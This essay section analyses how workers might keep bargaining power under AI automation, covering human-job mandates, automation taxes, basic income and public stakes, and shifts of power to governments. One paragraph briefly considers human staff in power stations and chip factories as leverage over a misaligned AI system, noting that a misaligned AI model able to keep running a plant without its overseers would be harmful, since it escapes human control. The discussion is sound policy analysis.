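A rule reserving a job for humans would protect the job but do little for the worker's pay if many other people could fill it. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, yet petrol-station attendants there generally don't earn high wages. Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 until 2023. Doctors gain far more from such rules because licences keep them scarce. Since 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified professional to refuse insurance cover for a treatment as medically unnecessary. Illinois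 banned AI therapy the same year.

Employers can satisfy a rule like California's with very little human work. If software prepares cases so that one doctor can sign 400 a day instead of 20, an insurer needs a twentieth as many doctors. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. To preserve human work, a mandate has to specify how much a person must do, and that requirement is harder to write and inspect than a requirement for a signature.

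Workers also need the political power to get the rule and keep it. California's legislature voted in 2023 and again in 2024 to require a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, and the governor vetoed both bills.

American railway firemen kept their rule for longer than most. Their job was to shovel coal, and in 1937 the railways agreed to keep them on diesel locomotives, which don't burn any. When the railways tried to end the arrangement, the unions threatened a national strike. The firemen could still have stopped the trains with the help of the other crews, but a strike would have hurt so many other people that Congress blocked it in 1963 and sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration. The arbitrators let the railways eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards.

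Some dockworkers have fought to restrict automation, and others have accepted it in exchange for money. About 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and won a 62% pay rise over six years, along with a ban on fully automated equipment. The contract runs until 2030, when they will have to win the ban again. In 1960, West Coast dockworkers gave up their restrictions on machinery in return for a promised $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Containers then removed most of the work. The West Coast dockworkers were paid for leverage they would probably have lost anyway, though a share of the savings would have been worth more to them than a fixed sum.

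A rule that requires human staff in power stations and chip factories could also preserve some leverage over a misaligned AI system, but only if the staff could run the plant themselves. An operator who has watched a screen for ten years while software made every decision would satisfy the rule, but the software could keep running the plant if she refused to work.

### Taxing the machine

An automation tax makes the machine a worse alternative for the employer, so it can raise wages even in firms that never pay it. The table uses the earlier example of a worker who produces 100, has a fallback of 20 and splits the gain equally with the firm. The firm's fallback is the machine's value.

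| What the machine would bring the firm before tax | Wage without a tax | Wage with a tax of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 55 |
| 50 | 35 | 45 |
| 80 | 20 | 30 |
| 90 | Replaced | 25 |
| 110 | Replaced | Replaced |

A fixed tax protects the worker only until the machine improves enough to be worth installing despite the tax. In the fourth row, the tax also wastes 10. The two sides have 100 between them with the worker in the job, but would have 110 before tax with the machine installed and the worker living on her 20. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, reach a similar conclusion from a much fuller model. They find a case for taxing robots while people who trained for routine jobs are still working, but none after those people have retired.

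Deciding what to tax is difficult in practice. Inspectors can count robot arms, but they would struggle to assess a chatbot subscription that lets six people do the work of ten, especially if the provider is abroad.

Governments could start by ending the tax advantage that machines have over workers. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of roughly 25% to 33%, and equipment and software at about 5%. This gives employers a tax reason to choose a machine over an equally productive worker. South Korea moved slightly in the other direction in 2017, when it announced a cut to a tax break for automation equipment.

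### Income without work

Under full automation, none of the measures discussed so far would help people much unless the law barred machines from working. Public wealth funds, basic income and similar schemes would give people a claim on output that doesn't depend on their being useful.

Some of these schemes would also help workers bargain today, though a basic income would do less to raise wages than payments made only to people without work. Suppose the worker in the example faces a machine worth 50, and the government gives everyone 10. She gets the 10 whether or not she takes the job, so her gain from taking it doesn't change and her wage stays at 35. If the government instead pays 10 only to people without work, her fallback rises to 30 and her wage to 40. A basic income could still help her by letting her hold out for longer, as savings do. New York, New Jersey, Oregon and Washington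 pay unemployment benefits to strikers after a waiting period, which adds to workers' leverage during a strike.

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that American unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, so that people who lose their jobs come into contact with a union. Several European countries have long had similar systems. IPPR similarly proposes a levy to fund "portable benefits", which workers could spend on union membership, training or legal help.

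However, whoever grants such a claim can take it back. When the Swedish government made membership of union-run unemployment funds much more expensive in 2007, the share of employees in unions fell from 77% to 71% within two years.

Alaska has tested the objection longer than anywhere else. The state has invested part of its oil income in a public fund since the 1970s and has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend to help close a budget deficit. The state's supreme court ruled that he could, because the constitution protects the fund but not the payments.

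Alaska is also the best evidence for the usual reply, that broad ownership gives many people a reason to defend it. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. Walker became deeply unpopular after his veto and abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and his successor had promised much larger payments. Alaskans have kept the dividend alive, but legislators have usually paid less than the old formula would give, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000. Alaskans also had jobs and votes throughout, so their case can't show how well people would defend a dividend if they had nothing else.

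Shares would be harder to take away from people than a government payment, since the government would have to confiscate property rather than cut a budget. But people can sell shares. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, often because they needed the money, and company managers and a few investors ended up in control. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also make the shares much more like a government payment.

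Shareholders seem to vote to defend their property. Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila (2016), in *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*, studied customer-owned Finnish companies that gave their customers shares when they converted to shareholder ownership. In the areas affected, the vote for right-of-centre parties rose by roughly two percentage points. If the public owned a large part of the AI industry, voters might well protect their dividends, and they might also vote against any rule that threatened the industry's profits.

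So far, a public stake in AI companies would be worth less per person than the headlines suggest. At the roughly $1.3 trillion valuation Anthropic sought when it listed, a tenth of the company would be worth about $380 per American. A public stake would have to cover much more of the economy, or the companies would have to grow enormously, before anyone could live on the proceeds.

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that everyone might receive a share of computing capacity instead of money. People could use their share, sell it or give it away. This is more interesting as a source of leverage than of income. If citizens held 30% of all computing and rented it to companies, they could together withdraw that 30% from the AI economy. But the computers would be in data centres run by others. Without something like the off-switches that Trammell and Ho imagine, the holders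 would have to rely on the operator's promise and a court willing to enforce it.

### When protection speeds up replacement

Higher labour costs give employers a reason to automate. In *People Versus Machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2018) studied US minimum wages between 1980 and 2015 and found that a $1 increase reduced the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that were automatable by 0.43 percentage points. The average effect was small, but it was much larger for some groups, including older workers in manufacturing.

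Regulation that raises wages doesn't inevitably reduce employment. A California law created a fast-food council and raised the minimum wage at large chains to $20 an hour in April 2024. Clemens, Edwards and Meer estimated that the increase reduced the industry's employment by 2.7%, while researchers at Berkeley found no loss. On either estimate, most workers kept their jobs and got a raise. A policy can be worth having even if it makes some automation happen sooner.

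Laws against dismissal have a less predictable effect. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, in *Robots and Labor Regulation*, compared industries in 19 Western countries between 2006 and 2016 and found fewer robots where the law protected workers more. A firm that can't easily dismiss people saves less by buying a machine. But Presidente (2023), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, found more robots in countries with labour-friendly institutions, especially in industries where firms had sunk a lot of money into plant. Those firms have the most to lose from a strike, so they have more reason to replace workers with robots.

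Both results could be right. Protection makes each replacement more expensive, while strong unions make employers keener to be free of them altogether. That is bad news for the workers with the most leverage, such as electricians on a delayed data centre, because employers will pay most to do without the people who can hold up the most money. (Neither study shows cause and effect, and industrial robots may be a poor guide to software that a firm can install in an afternoon.)

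### When power moves elsewhere

Employers can also move. *The Effect of State Policies on the Location of Manufacturing* (Holmes, 1998) compared counties on either side of the borders between US states with right-to-work laws, which weaken unions, and states without them. Manufacturing's share of employment was about a third higher just inside the right-to-work states. Holmes couldn't separate the effect of these laws from that of other policies that attract business, but the gap shows that state policies affected where factories located. Office work is easier to move than a factory. A union can respond by negotiating contract limits on offshoring, as the one at Oxford University Press did. In September 2026 an arbitrator ruled that the publisher had violated its agreement by laying off 13 people in 2024, and the union credited those limits, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Oxford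 University Press Workers Win Historic Offshoring Case*.

Regulation of AI companies can favour the biggest, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more sales. Europe's privacy law is the best-studied parallel. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after the law took effect in May 2018. The market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained the most. Similar concentration in AI would reduce customers' leverage more than workers', and a government may find a few large companies easier to supervise than many small ones. Legislators can also exempt small firms, as California did by applying the strictest duties in its 2025 AI safety law only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

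The greater danger is that a government gains the leverage and keeps it. Andersen and Ross found that oil producers became much less likely to democratise after they nationalised their oil, and the same might be true of a state that took over the AI industry. That state would also have better tools for preventing protests than the oil states had. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests.

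A government can more easily abuse its power over people who live on its payments if officials can suspend one person's payment for misconduct, because they can then threaten a critic with the loss of that income. When Alaska's governor halved the dividend, he had to halve it for all residents, which is why so many of them turned against him.
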